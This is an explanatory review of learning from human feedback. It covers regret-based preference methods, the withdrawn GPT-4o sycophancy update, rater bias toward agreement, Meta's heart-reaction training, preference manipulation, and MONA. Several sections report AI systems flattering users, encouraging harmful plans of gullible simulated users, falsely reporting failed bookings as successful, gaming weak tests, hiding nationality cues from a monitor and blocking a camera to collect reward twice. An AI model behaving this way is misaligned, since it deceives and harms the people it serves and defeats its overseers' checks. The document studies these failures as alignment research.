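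At the longest time horizon in each simulated robot task, SP3O beat three other methods without reward models for at least one segment length. However, the simulated rater knew the actual rewards that followed each segment, which no person would know. In a test on making a language model's output less toxic, a program compared sentences by their own toxicity scores, so expectations about the future played no part. The results support using short segments but don't show how people judge them.

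Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to language models in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. Their method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), defines the regret of a step as V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a), where μ is the policy that wrote the text. Suppose a model begins a proof well and then gets the rest wrong. The opening has no regret under the definition based on A*, because a perfect continuation was possible, but it has some under RePO's, because μ was likely to go wrong.

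RePO mostly outperformed direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With a 4-billion-parameter model, its length-adjusted win rate on one test of general replies was 55%, compared with 33% for DPO. But KTO, which learns from separate good and bad labels and doesn't use regret, reached 52% on that test and beat RePO on another by 64% to 60%. Results against KTO were also mixed on mathematics problems.

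The improvement over DPO is weak evidence for the regret account because the experiments did not test how people form preferences. The training comparisons for general replies were synthetic, those for mathematics depended on whether the answer was correct, and other language models judged the general replies.

### Teaching raters to fit the formula

A designer can also try to change how raters answer, rather than changing the algorithm to suit them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with the delivery game. They displayed each segment's partial return or regret, trained people to calculate one of them, or changed only the question. They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage answers based on partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage answers based on regret. Control groups received none of these interventions.

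| Method | Target | People in group | Answers moved towards target | Learned reward improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the number | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
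| Wording of the question | Partial return | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Wording of the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing raters the number works only if the designer already knows the reward function, and a designer who knows it has little need for raters. Training the raters and wording the question are practical, but the groups were very small, and the statistical tests treated answers as independent even though each person gave about 50. The learned rewards were assessed by comparing performance curves visually, without a significance test.

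Training people to judge by partial return made their answers fit the formula better but led to worse reward functions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problem, which remains even when people answer exactly as the algorithm assumes.

Training for regret may have failed to carry over to the new game because calculating regret is tiring, and participants trained to use it reported more trouble concentrating. They also had less room to improve, because in the new game regret already predicted untrained people's answers better than partial return predicted the answers of people who had just learned to use it.

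## Language models trained on user and rater judgements

Companies that train language models use judgements from paid raters, and some also use reactions from ordinary users, who get no training or instructions. Some errors in these judgements are noise, such as a tired rater pressing the wrong button, and enough ratings will cancel them out. If most people like being agreed with, their ratings are biased, and collecting more of them measures the bias more precisely without removing it. Ratings that were accurate when they were given can also become misleading if people come to expect more.

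Most of the evidence on language models concerns a bias that leads to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users who need correction.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

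ChatGPT users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The update added these ratings to training as an extra reward signal, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.7. If thumbs make up 20% of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.70 to 0.62. With the same scores but thumbs at 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.64 to 0.60.

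OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. TAMER's designers could assume that a trainer had already considered an action's long-term effects. Someone who has just read some advice may only know how it felt to read, so a thumbs-up can't be assumed to account for its consequences. OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

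OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the thumbs data. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks it is risky to include thumbs-up data at all because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

The update did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. That response came from thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Users' liking for flattery would raise a model's score on the first two, just as it had raised the reward in training, so the user test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy.

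As a stopgap, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the new wording, which told the model to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The company then restored the earlier model and promised to test for sycophancy before each release, block launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good, and give more weight to expert testers' impressions. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 106 models, cites a later document that describes a training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy.

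Shifting standards don't explain the failure well, since the model changed within days. But a slower change in how people used ChatGPT may have made the failure more harmful. OpenAI noted that people were asking for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, and flattery can do more damage there than in help with a spreadsheet.

### How much raters favour agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters favour replies that match the user's views. They used 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. They had a language model compare each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, then used those features to predict the rater's choice. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors. However, no single feature changed the probability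 of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters favoured truthful replies too.

They also tested 266 common misconceptions. Raters saw one reply that persuasively agreed with the misconception and another that corrected it and explained why. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The raters weren't the people who held the misconception, and they couldn't look anything up, so some of their mistakes probably came from being fooled rather than from enjoying agreement.

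The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 had a similar weakness. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic reply above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, the reward model scored the sycophantic reply higher for 95% of all misconceptions.

More recent measurements suggest that the bias varies a lot between groups of raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to score how much each reply in three datasets of human choices agreed with the user. The table shows how often raters chose the reply that agreed more with the user, minus how often they chose the one that agreed less, in percentage points.

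| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

A good reply should agree with a valid claim, so part of the overall preference for agreement is justified, but the +23.4 for invalid claims in Chatbot Arena is harder to justify. Chatbot Arena users vote on replies to their own messages, whereas HH-RLHF's raters were paid to judge as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a measured preference depends partly on whom researchers ask and how. The datasets also contain different conversations, so the table can't show that judging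 one's own claims causes the bias.

Noise can't explain the larger gaps, because with Chatbot Arena's 12,759 comparisons, independent random errors would typically move the overall gap by only about 0.6 points. The pattern doesn't suggest drift either, because the analysis compares groups of raters, not the same raters at different times.

Replacing the raters with an automated judge may not remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges instructed to emphasise values such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained using judges instructed to play those values down. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to have this effect, so the result shows a possible cause but not how common it is.

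### Sycophancy before preference training

A model can also be sycophantic before developers train it on preferences. They first train it to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and then on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage to find out when sycophancy appears.

Each model's sycophancy score after learning to imitate answers was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons (three models on three tests), by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one test, OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 79.6% to 81.8% during preference training, then to 93.5% in a later stage that rewards answers a program can check. The largest increase came from this later stage, which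 used no human judgements of the answers.

This weakens the claim that human feedback is the main cause of sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out live user ratings as a cause. All three models learned from stored comparisons, while the GPT-4o update added reactions from users. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began. Some kinds increased during that training, and the researchers argue that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it.

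Current models are still sycophantic in some settings. An Anthropic study quoted by Willison in May 2026 used an automatic classifier on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These rates aren't directly comparable to the 58.2% rate that *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites from a 2025 test, in which researchers challenged models' answers to medical and mathematical questions.

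### What users reward

Users seem to dislike frankness more than they enjoy extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy first, two instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and a standard version with no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the standard version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

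About 400 people then discussed policy or got feedback on their emails, each with one of the four versions. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the standard one, and the quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly. A company that chose between these versions by satisfaction alone would reject the accurate one but have no reason to make the standard one more sycophantic.

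Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a similar limit in an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. Their standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user already leaned towards. For a more sycophantic version, the gap was 59 points, but people found that version less useful and less enjoyable. They may also have been less willing to use it again, though that evidence is weaker (p < 0.10). In a comparison with 102 other models, Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

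The evidence is mixed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes experiments in which people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use such models again. The users who tried the GPT-4o update before its release also seemed to like it. People may enjoy flattery up to a point and in some situations. If so, the result depends on how sycophantic the model was to begin with.

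### Training on heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports Meta's results from training on the heart emojis that users can attach to its chatbot's replies. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, labelling every reply without one as 0. Most of these zeros must have come from people who never give hearts, so they are weak evidence about the replies.

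The researchers trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety. The researchers then tested each version with real users, on at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
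| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A rise of 28% means 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The models became more cheerful, and the increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. With the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a person who was still typing.

The goodbyes seem to be partly a credit assignment problem. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. A person who adds a heart to a farewell may be thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation. The reward model credits the last message, so training makes farewells more common instead of whatever the person was grateful for. Han and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits their description of hearts as a closing note.

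The reward model was also biased against refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when it is right. Filtering the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

### When only a few users are easy to influence

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a model can tell users apart, the majority's ratings can fail to outweigh those of a few users who reward bad advice.

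The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and used other language models to simulate users. In each round, the simulated users gave the latest version thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings. The conversations covered therapy-style talks, bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics.

When all the users could be won over by harmful replies, the chatbot began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. It encouraged people to take drugs or steal if they wanted to. When its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

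In the therapy-style conversations, the researchers then made only some of the users easy to influence. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

A calculation with invented ratings shows why the majority's ratings don't protect the minority. Suppose the gullible 2% of users give +1 for encouragement and −1 for sensible advice, and the other 98% do the opposite. Encouraging everyone earns an average of −0.96, and advising everyone sensibly earns +0.96. Encouraging only the 2% and advising the rest sensibly earns +1. That is only 0.04 more than advising everyone sensibly, but training can still produce this targeted policy if something in the conversation distinguishes the two groups. In the experiment, the chatbot saw a description of each user's character, and the targeting appeared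 even when the description didn't mention that the user was gullible.

The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of the filter clearly worked best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

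Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were easy to influence, they showed no difference from the original model. Models trained with extra safety data scored better than before on some of these tests but still encouraged harmful plans.

The main limitation is that no real people took part. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble and decided what the simulated users would reward. The study shows what can happen when a model is trained on such feedback, but not how many people would give it. However, models respond to information about their users even without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

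### Why a reward model goes stale

A reward model is based on what people preferred among the replies they saw at the time, so it can become outdated even if their standards stay the same. When "bye" appeared in 0.72% of replies, it usually came at the end of a pleasant conversation, so it was a reasonable sign of a satisfied user. It stops being a reasonable sign once a model uses it in the middle of conversations.

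People's priorities can also change as models improve. When half of all replies contain errors, raters mostly choose a correct reply over an incorrect one. Once nearly all replies are correct, raters may choose by tone or length, and the old comparisons contain little information about those preferences. Comparisons protect against the effect of raters becoming stricter towards everything, but not against this change in priorities.

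To tell drift from noise, a company could ask today's raters to judge some old pairs again. Suppose two raters working on the same day agree 73% of the time. If today's raters also agree with last year's 73% of the time, ordinary disagreement explains the mismatches. If they agree only 60% of the time, standards have probably changed. The test would not detect a bias that both groups share.

When a reward model becomes outdated, developers usually collect new judgements of the latest model's replies. This fixes the mismatch between old judgements and new behaviour, but not a bias in the judgements themselves. Williams and colleagues collected fresh ratings in every round, and the harmful behaviour became more extreme.

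Another remedy is to give old comparisons less weight. Suppose a company collects 100 comparisons a month for a year, and the share of people who prefer the longer reply falls steadily from 70% to 48%.

| Weighting | Average estimate for today (true value 48%) | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|
| All months equal | 59% | 1.4 points |
| Weight halves with each month of age | 50% | 2.9 points |

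Halving the weights removes most of the error due to drift but doubles the random error. If preferences hadn't changed, it would only have made the company's estimates less accurate. The company could instead include the date in the reward model and let the model learn the trend, though a past trend may not continue. It could also compare only judgements made close together in time, as Pref-GUIDE did, but that method's success with game-playing agents doesn't show how much language models would gain.

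### When a fixed reward is good enough

Treating the reward as fixed during a single training run is often reasonable. Han and colleagues' runs lasted one or two days, which leaves little time for people's standards to change. If a company updates its reward model before the next run, only the drift between collecting the judgements and using them matters.

There is also evidence that one reward model can stay useful for several versions of a chatbot. Han and colleagues used theirs to score ten versions that they hadn't trained to earn hearts. The average scores correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in hearts from real users. The correlation could be this high even if users had become less generous towards every version, but that wouldn't change which version was best. The result is weaker evidence about versions trained to maximise the score, and the repeated goodbyes appeared in those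 versions.

Pooling raters' judgements reduces noise but amplifies any bias the raters share. If each rater independently picks the better reply 60% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98%. If a shared bias lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, the figures fall to 32% and 2%. Paid raters have one advantage over users because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it, so it can only learn what works on raters in general.

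Most systems also penalise the model for moving far from where it started. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this with a constant β, which is larger when the penalty is weaker. In the standard form of this objective, the best policy is

π(reply) ∝ π₀(reply) · e^(β · r)

where π₀ is the starting model and r is the reward model's score. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a frank reply and a flattering one, and raters prefer the flattering one 55% of the time. The scores then differ by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β = 1, the trained model flatters 55% of the time. With β = 10, it flatters 88% of the time. A strong penalty therefore keeps a small bias small, but it also limits how much the model can learn from judgements that are right.

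Han and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they chose how much weight to give hearts. At a weight of 0.1, they gained hearts without obvious repetition, though goodbyes were already nearly three times as common as before. They found a workable weight by trying several and reading the replies.

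## What the mismatch means for reward misspecification

Reward misspecification is a gap between the reward used to train an agent and what people want from it. One cause is inaccurate feedback, as when a rater who can't check the facts prefers a persuasive falsehood. Another is treating feedback as the wrong kind of signal, as when an algorithm adds up ratings as if they were rewards, even though each rating already accounts for an action's future effects.

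*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) mentions both problems in one paragraph on misspecification. The first is the difficulty of choosing the right penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. The second is that human feedback depends on the agent's whole policy, as MacGlashan and colleagues found, and choosing penalties more carefully would not change this.

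### What more data can fix

The docking robot's trainer marks each move with its true action value: 10 for the door, 9 for entering the corridor and 10 for docking from there. Suppose she is careless, and each mark has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The robot averages the marks for each move, then chooses between the door, which is the better route, and the corridor.

| Marks per move | Chance of choosing the door if the robot compares the marks | Chance of choosing the door if it sums them (γ = 0.9) |
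|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 32% |
| 100 | 76% | Almost 0 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |

More marks or a more careful trainer would correct the comparing robot but make the summing robot more consistently wrong. The summing robot needs a different update rule, not better data, because its marks were already right on average. By contrast, better data can reduce errors that raters share, such as a liking for agreement, even though these don't average out. For example, raters could be allowed to look things up.

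A designer can check for this problem by asking whether the agent would still fail with a perfect trainer. Another test is to keep the same feedback and change only how the algorithm uses it, as Knox and Stone did with recorded mountain car feedback.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. If a thumbs-up reflects only the immediate experience of a reply, it is closer to a reward than to an action value, and a company that treats it as a judgment of long-term effects fails to account for them.

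### What a Markov reward can express

Markov reward functions, which depend only on the current step, cannot express every goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. Abel and colleagues tested a version of this hypothesis limited to Markov rewards. They described tasks as sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies or rankings of trajectories, and proved that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

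One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position and any of the four directions is acceptable. Another has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. For instance, a guard robot that walks back and forth between rooms A and B might have to lock either room's door and leave the other's open.

Suppose locking the door earns a in room A and b in room B, and leaving it open earns a′ in room A and b′ in room B. A correct round earns a + b′ or a′ + b. A wrong round earns a + b or a′ + b′. The two correct totals add up to a + a′ + b + b′, and so do the two wrong ones, so the correct rounds can't both earn more than the wrong rounds. Discounting multiplies b and b′ by γ, which doesn't change the argument.

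Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. A reward with several components can express more than a single number can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that such a reward can pick out any set of deterministic policies.

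Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, or between gambles over histories. A Markov reward can express the goal if and only if the preference meets five conditions:

1. Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
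2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better.
4. Continuity: a middling option is exactly as good as some gamble between a better one and a worse one.
5. Temporal indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed number γ(t), from 0 to 1.

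The first four are the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. With the fifth, the value u of a history that starts with step t and continues with h takes the familiar form

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Under the fifth condition, a shared first step may weaken a preference between continuations but must not reverse it. The guard robot's task breaks this condition because leaving door B open is better after the robot locks door A, but locking B is better after it leaves A open. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the reward hypothesis excludes goals whose values people can't compare or measure on one scale, as may be true of justice and mercy.

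These limits matter less for praise and criticism than they may seem to. Most trainers in the experiments had a goal that is easy to express as a Markov reward, such as getting a dog to a house without crossing the garden, but they gave a different kind of feedback. So proving that a suitable reward exists doesn't show that people will give it.

### Adding the trainer's expectations to the state

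In theory, a designer can make feedback Markov by adding the agent's past behaviour and the trainer's expectations to the state. Bowling and colleagues show that under the first four conditions alone, the reward for a step t after a history h can simply be the value that the step adds:

r(t; h) = u(h, then t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the value of the whole history, apart from a constant, so maximising their sum also maximises that value. The guard robot would only need to remember what it did with the other door.

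In general, though, the agent would have to remember its whole history, and with ten possible observation-action pairs per step, there are 10²⁰ different 20-step histories. Abel and colleagues therefore doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent with limited memory might be unable to compute them.

Enlarging the state also leaves part of the problem unsolved. The docking robot's marks are already Markov, and summing them still produces the wrong behavior. Bowling's construction avoids this because its rewards are differences in value, but enlarging the state doesn't make a trainer who gives action values switch to giving differences.

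Including the trainer's expectations in the state creates another problem. An agent that maximises its return chooses actions partly for their effect on the next state, so it can gain by changing what the trainer expects.

Suppose a trainer gives a robot +4 when its work goes from poor to good, −3 when it goes from good to poor, and 0 when it stays the same. If the state includes the quality of the robot's last piece of work, this feedback is a fixed function of the state and the action. A robot that always works well earns 0. One that keeps lapsing and recovering earns −3 + 4 = 1 per two-step cycle, or 50 over 100 steps. With a discount factor γ, lapsing and recovering still earns more than always working well if −3 + 4γ > 0, or γ > 0.75.

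If improving earns 4 and lapsing loses 4, a cycle adds up to 0, and the robot gains nothing by lapsing. Making the two equal in size is the undiscounted case of the potential-based shaping that Bahrpeyma reviews, with the quality of the work as the potential. The trainer could also keep giving more than 0.5 for each step of continued good work, but people tend to withdraw praise from an agent that has learned its task.

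The numbers in this illustration are invented. In the experiment with the three dogs, people on average praised the bad dog's improvement about as strongly as they criticised the good dog's lapse, so those ratings give no reason to expect that such a cycle would yield a positive total. If people leaned more towards praise, the total could become positive, but this would matter only to an agent that sums its feedback. A myopic robot that already works well would continue to do so, because it compares only the immediate feedback, which is −3 for lapsing and 0 for continuing.

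### When an agent can change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, treat the problem more generally. They add a person's cognitive state, θ, to the Markov decision process. It covers everything in the person that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the transition function

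T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a leads to the new state s′ and the new cognitive state θ′. The agent's action can therefore change both the world and the person who judges it.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer. Before he becomes one, Bob gives a reward of −100 for seeing them and +10 for being left alone. As a believer, he gives +100 for seeing them and −100 for being left alone. Suppose the system adds up the rewards Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20 and showing him the theories earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, so a system that maximizes the three-step total will convert him.

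Putting Bob's beliefs into the state doesn't settle whether the system should do this. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can express whatever rule a designer chooses for scoring a whole history, including the person's changes of mind. The state stores the history, and the agent receives the score as a single reward at the end. But the designer still has to choose the rule, and the obvious choice, scoring each step as the person judges it at the time, leads the system to convert Bob.

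Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a defect in each.

| Objective | Judgement that counts | Main defect |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's judgement at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's judgement at the end, applied to every step | Ignores any objections the person had before the influence |
| Initial reward | The person's judgement at the start, applied to every step | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
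| Natural shifts reward | The judgements the person would have come to without the system | Gives up on helping people develop better judgement than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The judgement at each step, but the system must not alter how the person develops | May leave little to do except nothing |
| Myopic reward | The judgement of the current step only | Makes the system less capable and still allows some influence |
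| Privileged reward | The judgement of one cognitive state that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which one is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach must find the system at least as good as inaction | May leave only inaction |

An assistant can still have a reason to influence people even if its reward is fixed at the start. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate living as one. An assistant that maximises his initial reward would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

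The mathematics alone can't show which objective is right. Carroll and colleagues reuse Bob's numbers for Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercise, but wants the nudges once she has exercised. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob, even though the two decision problems are identical.

The same choice arises in a milder form when a trainer's standards rise. If the robot's work is always judged by her initial standard, the robot can stop improving once its work is passable, but if it is judged by whatever standard she holds at the time, the robot gains by keeping her expectations low.

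A shorter horizon prevents some influence by ruling out plans that take too long or produce reward too late. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in simple cases where the influence is permanent, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile if the person's average real-time reward after it can be higher than the best average without it. However, a system with a short horizon can miss later harm. For example, one that optimizes only the next step keeps showing clickbait because it counts the click but not the user's later loss of trust.

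These small, constructed examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The chatbots that learned to target gullible simulated users don't show how often either, since they exploited an existing weakness. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows how the person would judge everything in every cognitive state. Choosing between objectives is difficult even with that knowledge, so collecting more feedback wouldn't remove the difficulty.

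### Judging far ahead and optimising one step

Clickbait misleads a myopic system because a click measures only the immediate response. If the signal for each step included the later loss of trust, the system could avoid clickbait without looking ahead. TAMER relies on trainers to account for later effects in their feedback because this makes learning easier, and it may also make an agent safer.

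*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) mentions Paul Christiano's 2014 idea of approval-directed agents as an earlier proposal with a similar aim. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

The ratings have to show how much better one action is than another, as well as which is best. Suppose a robot thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a safe detour has 0.01, so the robot crosses. If the ratings are instead action values, with 10 for a safe crossing, −10,000 for a collapse and 9 for the detour, crossing has an expected rating of about −90, so the robot takes the detour.

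MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In each state, the agent learns to take the action with the highest value of

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward, and approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead adds the rewards the agent expects from all later steps.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return from an unwanted plan that needs at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current reward and approval but not later states or rewards. Its training therefore gives it no incentive to lapse now to earn praise for recovering later. The agent can still gain by making its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

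Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The ordinary agent learned to write very simple tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA agent earned less reward but did better on separate, more thorough tests. The researchers told the model it was a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much, and they believe this instruction affected what it learned.

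In another task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, then based its decisions on that tone. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality almost never caught this. The MONA agent did about as well as an agent can without knowing the nationality.

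The remaining task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small grid. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in. An agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent did the task as intended, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even when the approval was very noisy, some horizons were long enough for good performance but too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

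MONA works only if the approval is a forecast made without seeing the results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the decision a frozen model made after reading the rewritten application. The agent went back to hinting at nationality, because the frozen model responded to the hints.

This makes it harder to correct shortsighted ratings. One remedy is to let users rate advice after they see how it turns out, and OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction may do this. Such ratings can correct a user's mistaken forecast, but they can also reward a plan that succeeded for reasons the user never understood, which MONA is meant to prevent.

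### When the overseer can't see far enough

A MONA agent won't learn a good plan if its overseer doesn't recognise that the plan is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a mistake and only later understood that it was brilliant, so an overseer would probably have rated it badly. In their January 2025 paper, they advised against training the systems of the time with MONA. They thought people could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and they developed the method for more capable systems.

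Overseers are also expensive, so a practical version would probably use a model that predicts their approval. Heath (2026) tried this on the grid task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. One model predicted the probability of the intended behaviour, another predicted the probability of cheating, and the approval was the first probability minus the second.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
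|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows come from data published with the original experiments. The bottom row comes from a new run of only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath attributes its low success rate to too little training. If that is right, the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that seldom pushes one box into the hole may also be unable to carry out the longer plan needed to push in two. The approval models also had to learn what cheating looks like, whereas MONA is supposed to work when nobody can recognise it.

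MONA deals with the wrong kind of signal by optimising only the current step and leaving foresight to the overseer, but it doesn't correct inaccurate approval scores. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it can't prevent sycophancy, because a single flattering reply can earn high approval without any planning ahead. Training a chatbot on ratings of single replies already resembles MONA, and it can still produce flattery. An approval model that learns from judgements made at different times could also mix old standards with new ones, as TAMER does.

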